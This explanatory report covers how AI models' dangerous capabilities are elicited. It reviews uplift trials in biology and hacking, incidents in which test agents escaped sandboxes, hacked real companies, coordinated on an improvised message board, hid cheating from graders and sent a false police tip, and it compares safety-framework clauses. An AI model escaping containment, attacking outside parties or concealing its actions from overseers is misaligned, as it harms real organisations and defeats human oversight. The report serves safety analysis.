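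But the models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the novices 25%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that many could have improved their scores by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. That takes almost no skill, but it works only if someone has already written a good question, as experts had done for these tests. Some participants had written prompts or tested language models before, so they were novices in biology but not necessarily in elicitation.

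Like Larch 1, recent models can still need an expert to point out what matters. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents real laboratory records up to the point of a decision and asked them to choose the next experiment, without telling them which evidence mattered. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they weren't using.

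In hacking, the need for such a person has fallen much further. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. The researchers themselves used a one-paragraph prompt, in which they essentially asked the model to find a security vulnerability in a program. The model then read the code, formed hypotheses and tested them without further help.

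The account of the engineers doesn't include the number of failed attempts, and the engineers were presumably much better with computers than the teenager. Security researchers also designed the process for the larger searches, in which copies of the model examined different files and a final copy checked the reports, but anyone can imitate that process once it is public. The older Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for flaws in Firefox only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview produced 181 when the researchers repeated the experiment. (The test version lacked some of the browser's usual defences.) Since the users' request could stay so simple, most of the improvement must have come from the model.

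Repetition can also replace skill. Anthropic ran its search on the operating system OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, or $20 a run. Suppose the teenager's plain request leads Larch 1 to write the expert's instructions for itself in one run out of 100, and it then succeeds 90% of the time. Each run has a 0.9% chance of producing an attack. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 runs is

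$$1 - 0.991^{100} \approx 0.60,$$

at a cost of about $2,000. He doesn't need to understand the attack, because he can see whether the program crashes or, better still, have the model check. In the earlier estimate, untrained attackers had no chance with Larch 1, which would hold only if they gave up after a few tries.

### When one model brings out another's abilities

A user may also ask one model to work on another. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes an experiment in which the coding agent Claude Code fine-tuned Evo 2, a biology model. Evo 2's developers had left certain virus data out of its training for safety, and a team of experts had already shown that further training could restore some of the missing ability.

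Lukosiute, who had no background in biology, repeated that work with Claude Code in a weekend for about $760, while the original had taken several weeks. The agent assembled the data, adapted the training software and ran the training. It never refused or asked about her purpose. She still had to correct some problems, and a restarted agent failed to reapply a fix that an earlier agent had made.

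The comparison isn't quite fair, because Lukosiute could use training software released after the experts did their work. She had also been an AI engineer, so she lacked only one of the two kinds of expertise the task used to require. The retrained model predicted the viruses in its training data better, but its improvement on a small set of new ones was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues consider the model low-risk because better ones are already public. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can do much of the technical work of fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about how much danger this adds.

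### Carrying out advice in the physical world

A hacker may be able to do everything on a computer, but someone making a biological weapon has to do laboratory work, and following a protocol is much harder than writing one. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, one study found that non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet.

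*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the laboratory part. The researchers gave 153 novices up to eight weeks to complete tasks that used a harmless virus and together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and half could also use leading models with their safety filters off. Getting the models to comply was therefore not much of an obstacle, and the trial mainly measured how well people could get good advice and carry it out.

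Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group got further at most stages. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Because so few people in either group finished the core tasks, the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit.

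Hong and colleagues suggest that participants had trouble eliciting the models' full abilities. Participants had received four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though images might have helped with troubleshooting. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because laboratory techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

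*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) shows that a lack of hands-on skill only partly explains why the novices failed. It examines one task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA from a supplied set and join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, of whom only 12 (21%) succeeded. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate among those who had a chance of succeeding was therefore as high as 41%.

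Much of what looked like clumsiness came from wrong decisions made on a computer, often after bad advice from a model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poor prompts better. A trial with current models might therefore find a larger benefit, even if novices are no better at the manual work. But the reanalysis doesn't show how large the benefit would be, because nobody repeated the laboratory work with the newer advice.

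A later test of planning also found no clear benefit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either a new model, Beam, or the older Kimi K3. It concludes that neither model gives novices material help. However, the trial was too small for a statistically significant result, and comparing two models doesn't show how novices would do without either.

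The limits of AI in the laboratory affect professionals too. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, covered in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it with experiments.

### Where a shortage of skill still protects

In hacking, models have taken over much of the work of finding and exploiting flaws in common software, but they are probably less useful against unusual systems. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that Mythos Preview is likely to be weakest on software unlike its training data, such as medical devices and industrial controls, but that an attacker who knows such a system well could still use the model very effectively. The teenager might therefore get into the hospital's office computers but not its infusion pumps. Anyone estimating the risk of an attack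 on the pumps can still count the shortage of specialists as some protection.

In biology, the need for expertise is falling faster for computer work than for lab work. As long as novices still fail at the physical steps, this limits the risk that better elicitation can add. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about a future repeat of the laboratory trial. They associated a fivefold benefit from AI with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If the likelihood of an outbreak caused by novices rose in proportion to their success, novices would now account for about a quarter of the overall likelihood, since multiplying that quarter by five would double the total. This estimate is rough, because such a result would also change forecasters' views about what AI could do for experts.

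Developers can also notice much more easily when a model enables unskilled users to hack than when it enables them to do laboratory work. A developer can have an untrained employee type a plain request in the evening and check for a working exploit in the morning. METR estimates that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. Safety frameworks with thresholds that refer to novices may therefore have to rely on trials of models that are already out of date.

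## Capabilities that models reached without being asked

The teenager who asks Larch 2 how to break into a hospital's computers chooses the harm and leaves the method to the model. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported cases in which nobody had chosen the harm or the method. During tests and internal work, their models broke into other organisations' computers, and one sent the police a false tip. People had still supplied some of the causes, such as an instruction to hack something, a very large token budget or a task with no legitimate solution. The more people had supplied, the less we can infer from a case about how a model behaves in ordinary use.

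### Hacking exercises that spread to real companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI (2026) wrote soon afterwards that the test prompts models to attempt advanced attacks by complex routes. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left out the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never intended to release.

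The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment with no direct internet access, where they could install software only through an internal package service. According to OpenAI's full technical report, they found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks, found login details that its users had left exposed on the internet, and took over parts of its live systems between July 11 and 13. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands in one place to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. Separate runs shared discoveries and stolen login details on a message board they had improvised inside the package service.

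OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but it had not told them to leave the sandbox, attack Hugging Face or talk to one another. It wanted each agent to find and exploit the flaw in its task without looking up the answer. People told the models to hack and removed some of the obstacles, but the models chose the target and worked out how to reach it.

Some of the tasks may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898, or 22%, but these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700:

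$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer they could work, and OpenAI had given some of them far more tokens than its customers can use. A high token limit is good practice when testers want to know what attackers could get out of a model, but here it also gave the agents time to run out of legitimate ideas and try illegitimate ones.

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve secret data. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up meant that it did. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious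 software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

Anthropic at first mainly blamed the set-up, because the models had usually described what they found as part of a simulation. It had changed its view by September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the run and edited the evidence in front of it. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model more readily acknowledged possible harm but went on attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company and assumed that the exercise included it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. The false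 statement about the internet therefore explains only part of what the models did.

These three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online, or about one in 23,500. A later search found a fourth incident. But in a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. The first rate is much lower partly because it covers several models and many runs in which the same situation never arose. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully in about 30% of their runs in the copy, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

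AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and its actions affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%.

In all these exercises, someone had told the model to attack something, so Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. This is plausible for attacks on the scale of the one on Hugging Face, but models have also broken rules and security barriers during tasks unrelated to hacking.

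### Break-ins during ordinary tasks

Two months before the Hugging Face incident, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. It couldn't open them because it had no internet access, though OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent reasoned about the problem at length, then tried and failed to break into the package service to get online. Four days later, another agent needed a protein file it couldn't reach and left a note on the same service asking other agents to upload it. Such notes grew into the first version of the message board.

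In another training task, an agent had to edit a post on a social media site so that it showed a particular update time, but the site gave the agent no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser had unrestricted privileges. It used them to take full control of the machine and changed the time.

These cases resemble Larch 2's more than the attack on Hugging Face does. Nobody had mentioned security, and the agents turned to hacking because they could see no other way to finish an ordinary job. But people had still contributed to the behaviour. The agent that changed the time earned a reward for it, and such rewards can make a model more likely to do the same again. OpenAI found that unauthorised probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. Further training is a form of elicitation, so OpenAI had in effect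 elicited a habit that it didn't want. A capability that a model appears to reach unaided may depend heavily on rewards that nobody checked closely enough.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 9, 2026) also reports four types of unasked action outside hacking exercises. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal and considers the behaviour much less severe than the earlier attacks.

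The sensitive form was for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On the murder page, it wrote that it remembered seeing someone nearby who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which forbade Claude to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't forbid it to submit forms.

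Haiku 4.5 needed no dangerous capability to do this, since any model that can use a web browser can fill in a form. Better elicitation in a capability test would therefore have given no warning. The designers hadn't asked the model to pose as a witness, but they had created much of the situation, because a model that has to invent tasks for random web pages will sooner or later find a form it shouldn't submit.

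Running commands on someone else's server takes at least some hacking skill, so that case is better evidence of a capability that a model used without being asked. It's hard to say how often this happens. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of records it reviewed or the share of runs affected.

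A person who elicits a dangerous capability knows about it, but when a model uses one unasked, people may not notice for weeks. Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the false tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). OpenAI connected the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents four days after Hugging Face announced it. In June, OpenAI's staff had seen agents using the package service as a message board, but decided that they didn't need to stop the test. Some agents also tried to hide their cheating from the automated grader, although OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. Known cases are therefore a minimum, even though Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as severe as its four attacks.

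### Tests that supply the opportunity

Testers can study this behaviour without waiting for accidents by creating the opportunity for it. After its incidents, Anthropic built tasks that a model can't complete without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox. Of the models it tested, Mythos 5 was the most prone to leave its sandbox or act against parties outside the exercise.

In such tasks, a model must either give up or cross a boundary. They show what it does when it is stuck, but not how often it gets stuck in ordinary work. A model may also stay within the boundary only because it can't find a way out, so a good result doesn't prove restraint.

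*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gives an agent the dangerous capability as well as the opportunity to use it. The agent gets a task, two simulated tools that can complete it (one safe, one harmful) and a warning about the consequences of using the harmful one. The safe tool then returns an error every time, while the agent comes under pressure, for example from a deadline or a shortage of money. The benchmark has 5,874 such tasks in hacking, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which means a model copying or deploying itself without human control.

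Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% for its tendency to choose the harmful tools. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when those tools had alarming names and 59.3% when they had innocent ones, although the descriptions and warnings were the same. For instance, a tool with "force privilege escalation" in its name got a new name that mentioned only enabling direct access to a log. The model's caution depended heavily on the name, which is worrying because dangerous actions in ordinary work rarely have alarming names.

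Sehwag and colleagues give every run the right circumstances and the capability, which sets $c$ and $k$ in the autonomy chain to 1, so they measure only $h$, the chance that the model then acts harmfully. They say that the models couldn't have carried out the harmful actions unaided, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 79% suggests what it might do if it acquired the capability later, rather than showing that it was dangerous in practice. The safe tool that never works resembles the unsolved tasks in ExploitGym and the website with no way to set the time. The ready-made harmful tool beside it is less realistic, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had to make their own.

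### Harmless requests that lead to harm

A tester can supply much less than this and still get harmful behaviour. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The tests start from ordinary tasks in an existing benchmark. A language model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during a task and slightly rewords the request to make that harm more likely. The agent attempts the reworded task, and the language model then revises the wording based on what the agent did. Every version of the request must be realistic and have no harmful purpose.

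In one example, the user wanted a remote-login account with limited rights. The agent switched on password logins for the whole system, which made every account easier to attack. Jones, Zhang and colleagues count only harm that the agent worked towards deliberately, judging by its written reasoning, not slips such as clicking the wrong button. Even so, the agent may have believed that the user wanted the change, in which case it misread the request rather than knowingly breaking a rule to finish the job.

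The program brought out harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku in up to 72.5% of its starting points for operating-system tasks and 60.8% of those for tasks involving several applications. Wordings that worked on one agent often worked on others, so their effect doesn't depend only on one model's quirks.

These percentages are not rates of harm in ordinary use, because the program searched for wordings that would cause trouble. If $B$ is the set of harmless requests, the program looks for

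$$\max_{p \in B} s_m(p),$$

whereas $O_m$ is the average over the inputs that the model actually receives. The search is therefore a form of elicitation, except that the tester may not ask for anything harmful. If only one real request in 100,000 resembled a wording that the program found, such wordings would cause harm in at most one request in 100,000, even if the agent failed every time.

But the search does show that an instruction that leaves something out can lead to harm, even without an attacker or pressure. Jones, Zhang and colleagues argue that users can't avoid this by being more careful, because nobody can list every constraint they have in mind. Anthropic's instructions to Haiku 4.5 were also incomplete. They ruled out five kinds of action, and the model found a sixth.

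### Inventing a method and using a known one

Some of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face used discoveries that others had left behind, which makes the attack weaker evidence that strong models can reach almost any capability on their own. OpenAI reports that one agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol took a stolen credential from the message board and used it to read protected data. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found code and key material from the earlier attacks and used them to regain administrator access to the package service.

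An agent that starts with nothing has to think of a way in and then make it work, which in the earlier notation means getting from $p$ to $q$ and then succeeding from $q$. If it finds another agent's notes, it starts much closer to $q$. No person wrote the notes, so the agents as a group still found the way in without human help, but the second agent's success is weak evidence that it would have found the way in alone.

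A tester could check separately whether a model can think of an idea and whether it can carry it out. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could invent a method for training AI that is as good as a recent human method it hasn't seen. If the model fails at first but succeeds once the tester describes the human method, it had the skill to carry out the method but lacked the idea. If it still fails, carrying out the method must be hard for it too.

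Giving the model that description would be fair in a test of misuse, because an attacker could read about the method and paste it in, but it would spoil a test of what the model would reach alone. Training a new model on text that describes the method causes the same problem, because nobody can then find out whether the model would have invented it. Such training can also turn a capability that a human has to elicit into one that a model uses without being asked. If the expert who found the prompt for Larch 1 publishes it, Larch 2 may learn the three steps in training and later follow them unprompted, even if it would never have thought of them itself.

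Models may find methods unaided more easily in hacking than in many other fields, because hacking gives quick feedback. An agent that tries a stolen password finds out at once whether it works, while one that tries a new training method has to run expensive experiments and judge the results honestly. If this difference matters, we should expect models to first reach dangerous capabilities unaided in fields where they can easily check whether they have succeeded.

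### Ability, tendency or both

In the Hugging Face incident, the models carried out a long attack on a company's live systems without human direction. This shows that they had the ability to do so and, under the conditions of the test, the tendency. The ability also matters for misuse, because an attacker with a similar model could launch such an attack just by naming a target. OpenAI concludes that organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction.

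It is less clear that this tendency carries over to ordinary use. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the system prompt and scaffold from its products could reduce the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. This is reassuring about those products, but a company that runs the same model with its own bare prompt can't rely on the lower rate.

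The spreadsheet and the social media post show that the tendency doesn't depend on an instruction to hack. They are the best evidence here for autonomous harm rather than misuse, although both come from training, and the model's attempt to get online during the spreadsheet task failed. The false police tip and the PropensityBench scores are evidence only of tendencies, because the tip required no special skill and the benchmark's designers had given the models the means.

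These cases don't show how often a released model would do something severely harmful in ordinary work, which depends on situations that testers may not think of. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had never given a model a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. Its audits did not reveal what the model would do in such an exercise.

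## How safety frameworks define the elicitation attackers can be expected to manage

The attack on Hugging Face surprised the people running the test, but every developer knows that some people will try to misuse its models. Before testing for misuse, a developer has to make assumptions about those people's skill, access and budget. In the earlier notation, the best result an attacker can get from a model is $H_m(a,b)$, where $a$ is the person and $b$ the budget. Two developers could test the same model honestly and reach opposite conclusions if one assumes the attacker is a student and the other assumes a criminal gang.

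Reasonably foreseeable elicitation is the elicitation effort that we can fairly expect a developer to anticipate and match in its tests. The main laws and company frameworks contain parts of this idea, mostly in different wording.

### What the law treats as foreseeable

Lawyers often use foreseeability to decide what a manufacturer has to guard against. A chair maker, for example, should expect people to stand on a chair to change a light bulb. Article 3(13) of the EU's AI Act applies the same idea to AI, defining "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Interaction with other systems matters for elicitation because an attacker may put a model in a scaffold or have a second model write prompts for it.

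However, this definition covers AI systems with an intended purpose, and the Act uses it mainly in its rules for high-risk products, such as software that screens job applicants. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. For the most capable of these models, the Act regulates "systemic risk", which includes reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety and society.

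The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* comes closer to the idea of foreseeable elicitation. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the Act. Developers that sign it agree that their risk assessments should consider, "as reasonably foreseeable", the software others may build the model into and the computing power available when it runs. Both are means of elicitation, so a developer that tested the model only in a chat window couldn't claim that its use in such software was unforeseeable.

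California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed type, such as one in which the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law sets no standard for how hard testers must try to elicit the capabilities that could contribute to such harm. Instead, it requires large developers to publish their own frameworks and comply with them.

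*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. Vague commitments also make violations hard to prove. If a company commits to matching the elicitation of "realistic" attackers and decides for itself which attackers are realistic, an outsider will struggle to show that it tested too little.

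### What developers promise to match

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes tests intended to approximate everything that the adversary in OpenAI's threat model could extract from a model. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the best scaffolds available at the time. They aim for the "high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", which depends on how much access those actors would have to the model. If OpenAI plans to release a model's parameters, for example, its testers should also fine-tune the model, since anyone who downloads it could do the same.

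OpenAI treats the results of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge later, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. It says it accounts for this uncertainty and watches for new techniques, but it doesn't set a minimum safety margin.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to show that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers could not get sufficiently useful results from a model. The researchers would test a version without safety training, because Anthropic assumed that attackers might jailbreak the public version or steal the parameters. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

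Anthropic also described in general terms the resources attackers might have. It considered techniques available to a "moderately resourced group" and excluded those that need confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. An intelligence agency's private collection of software flaws would therefore not count. The company left some headroom in case someone stole or fine-tuned the model in the months after testing, though it acknowledged that such effects are very difficult to estimate.

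Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, no longer has an elicitation clause and uses the word "elicitation" only in its history of changes. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the policy has centred on the arguments a developer should be able to make. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing the model. Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry and expects to meet it, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

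A strong argument of this kind would probably still require good elicitation, but the policy doesn't specify how good. In other ways, it is more specific than the old policy. For novel weapons, it defines the attacker as a "well-resourced team", such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic also plans to make its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. Few other goals in these documents compare testers directly with other people trying to do the same thing.

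Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, testers seek to apply "appropriate" scaffolding and computation, so that they assess the systems people are likely to build with a model. Google warns that other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, so evaluations need to be conservative. The warning appears in a note about models that speed up AI research, but Google doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into that field than it does, so the warning applies mainly to misuse. A gang that specialises in attacking hospitals may well spend more time on such attacks than Google's testers do, and Google doesn't specify how conservative its tests have to be to allow for this.

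The European Commission's code sets two minimum standards. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, and they must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk scenario. If the relevant attacker is a novice, the state of the art is the more demanding standard. If it is a government with secret methods, matching the attacker would be more demanding, and perhaps impossible. (The code also requires tests to match a model's expected use, which matters more for harm that a model causes on its own.)

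The table compares the attackers that these documents assume.

| | Attacker | Access | Resources | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | The adversary in each threat model, including novices for known biological and chemical weapons | A version with almost no refusals, plus fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the parameters | Best available scaffolds and settings, with no budget given | No fixed period, but OpenAI reassesses as techniques improve |
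| Anthropic, 2025 | Realistic attackers, up to a moderately resourced group | Jailbroken or stolen model | Scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts, but no confidential information | The months after testing, with a new assessment after six months of better methods |
| Anthropic, 2026 | People with basic technical training, or a well-resourced team for novel weapons | Anthropic's products or a stolen model | Millions of dollars for the well-resourced team, otherwise unspecified | No period for elicitation, but a risk report every three to six months |
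| Google, 2026 | Actors with low to medium resources for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and none named for hacking | Released or stolen model | "Appropriate" scaffolds and computation | Until the next assessment |
| European Commission code | Misuse actors relevant to each scenario | The version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate | State-of-the-art techniques and adequate computation | At least 20 business days of testing for most evaluations |

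Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the danger levels to allow for the time between assessments. A model that crosses an alert threshold might reach the danger level before its next assessment. These thresholds resemble the safety margin described earlier, but Google publishes no figures for how much or how quickly elicitation could improve.

METR quotes Microsoft's commitment to extrapolate from the resources its testers use to those available to the actors in each threat model. Meta tries to account for the tools and scaffolds that a particular attacker might use, and may also consider the attacker's money and access to laboratories. Amazon runs "maximal capability evaluations" to find the limits of what its models can do. Testers who could find those limits wouldn't need to know anything about attackers, but in practice they have to decide when to stop testing.

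### How companies score on elicitation

In December 2025, METR found elicitation clauses in seven of 12 published frameworks: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. The five without one came from Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. METR counted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's new policy has no such clause, so the count is now six if none of the other companies has changed its position since.

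These clauses vary in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the same 12 companies on how well they justify that their elicitation is thorough enough to match attackers' efforts. OpenAI scored 90% for describing several methods in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75% because they recognised the need to match realistic attackers but gave no quantities. Five companies scored zero.

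Even the 90% score needs some caution, because OpenAI's clause gives no figure for an attacker's money, time or computing power either. The researchers acknowledge that they graded whether commitments exist, not how good they are, and that the scores involve judgement. They also graded documents, so a company that tests thoroughly but writes little would score badly. Companies can also fail to do what their documents promise. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results.

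Scores were much lower for monitoring changes outside the company, such as shifts in attackers' abilities and the falling cost of elicitation. Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind did best with 50%, and Meta got 25% for recognising that money may become less of a barrier to misuse. A company that monitors only its own models' capabilities could easily miss such changes.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared eight companies' reports on tests of models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the European code's elicitation requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported several elicitation techniques. The institute recorded no mention of any by Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, although Meta's framework contains an elicitation clause. Companies may do more than they report, but outsiders can't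 check the unreported work.

Reports that do describe elicitation can still omit important details. OpenAI said it used helpful-only models, scaffolds and special prompts where relevant, but didn't say in which tests. Readers therefore can't tell whether a low score came from a model that was free to answer or from one that kept refusing.

### Attackers without a budget

The number of attempts that testers allow shows how much a vague clause leaves open. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic reported results for five attempts on a long virology test, OpenAI allowed 12 on some hacking tests, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 on its own hacking tests. Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time on a dangerous task, the attempts are independent, and one success is enough. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

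$$1 - 0.95^n,$$

which is 23% for five attempts, 46% for 12 and 92% for 50. A developer that used any of these numbers could say that it had matched a realistic attacker. But an attacker who can run a program all night could easily make 50 attempts at a hacking task, and at the $10 that AISI's long runs cost on average, they would cost $500. With a laboratory procedure, where each attempt may take weeks and use up materials, five may be generous.

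The right budget therefore depends on the task, which is a good reason not to set a single budget for everything. A company could still set one for each threat model. A clause on hacking might assume a gang with $50,000, three months and no access to the model's parameters, and a clause on biological weapons might assume two graduates with a small laboratory. Others could then argue about whether those attackers are realistic, which they can't do when the policy describes attackers only as "realistic".

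Tests of safeguards have similar gaps. OpenAI suggests, among other measures, tracking how often testers get past a model's refusals relative to the resources they use, which shows how much effort a successful attack takes as well as whether one is possible. But SaferAI's researchers found that no company committed to a measurable standard, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic deliberately left open the number of hours, the level of access and the pass mark for testing its safeguards. It explained that a sensible pass mark depends partly on how well the company monitors use and how quickly it can respond to jailbreaks. For example, a safeguard that fails after 100 hours of testing may be good enough if the company repairs it the same day, but much too weak if the repair takes a month.

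### Thresholds that name novices

Several thresholds depend on how much a model helps people with little expertise. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and both of Anthropic's policies give the example of an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Google refers to actors with low to medium resources. These descriptions cover scientific training or resources, but not skill at eliciting a model's abilities. A chemistry graduate may write worse prompts than a programmer who has never been in a laboratory.

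A developer that measures such a threshold by letting novices write their own prompts may therefore be relying on those prompts being poor. Suppose two of 100 novices given Larch 1 produce a working attack on the unpacking program, and the developer concludes that the model gives novices little help. A month later, the security expert publishes the three-part prompt, with which 90 of the same 100 people could produce the attack. The developer's conclusion is wrong, even though the model is the same and the novices have learned nothing about security.

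To detect this problem, the developer could give half the novices the best prompts and scaffolds its testers have found. Comparing the two halves would show how what novices can do today differs from what they could do after a leak. Such trials would still be slow and expensive in biology.

OpenAI partly solves the problem by using the best available scaffolds. Its automated tests measure what a well-equipped person could get from a model, even if the threshold is about novices. They may overstate the danger from a beginner who has only a chat window, but tools and prompts spread, so results with good elicitation better predict what beginners will be able to do a few months after release. With a model like Larch 2, which finds the method from a plain request, a beginner may already get almost as much as a well-equipped person.

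These thresholds also depend on what the novices would have had without the model. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Google with a world that has no generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's 2026 policy gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose that 2% of novices would succeed at a task with the tools of 2021, 10% with a model from 2023 and 15% with the newest model. The newest model adds 13 percentage points by the first comparison but five by the second. An old baseline is more cautious because it shows how much a series of small improvements adds up to, even if each one would look harmless by itself.

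### Many people searching at once

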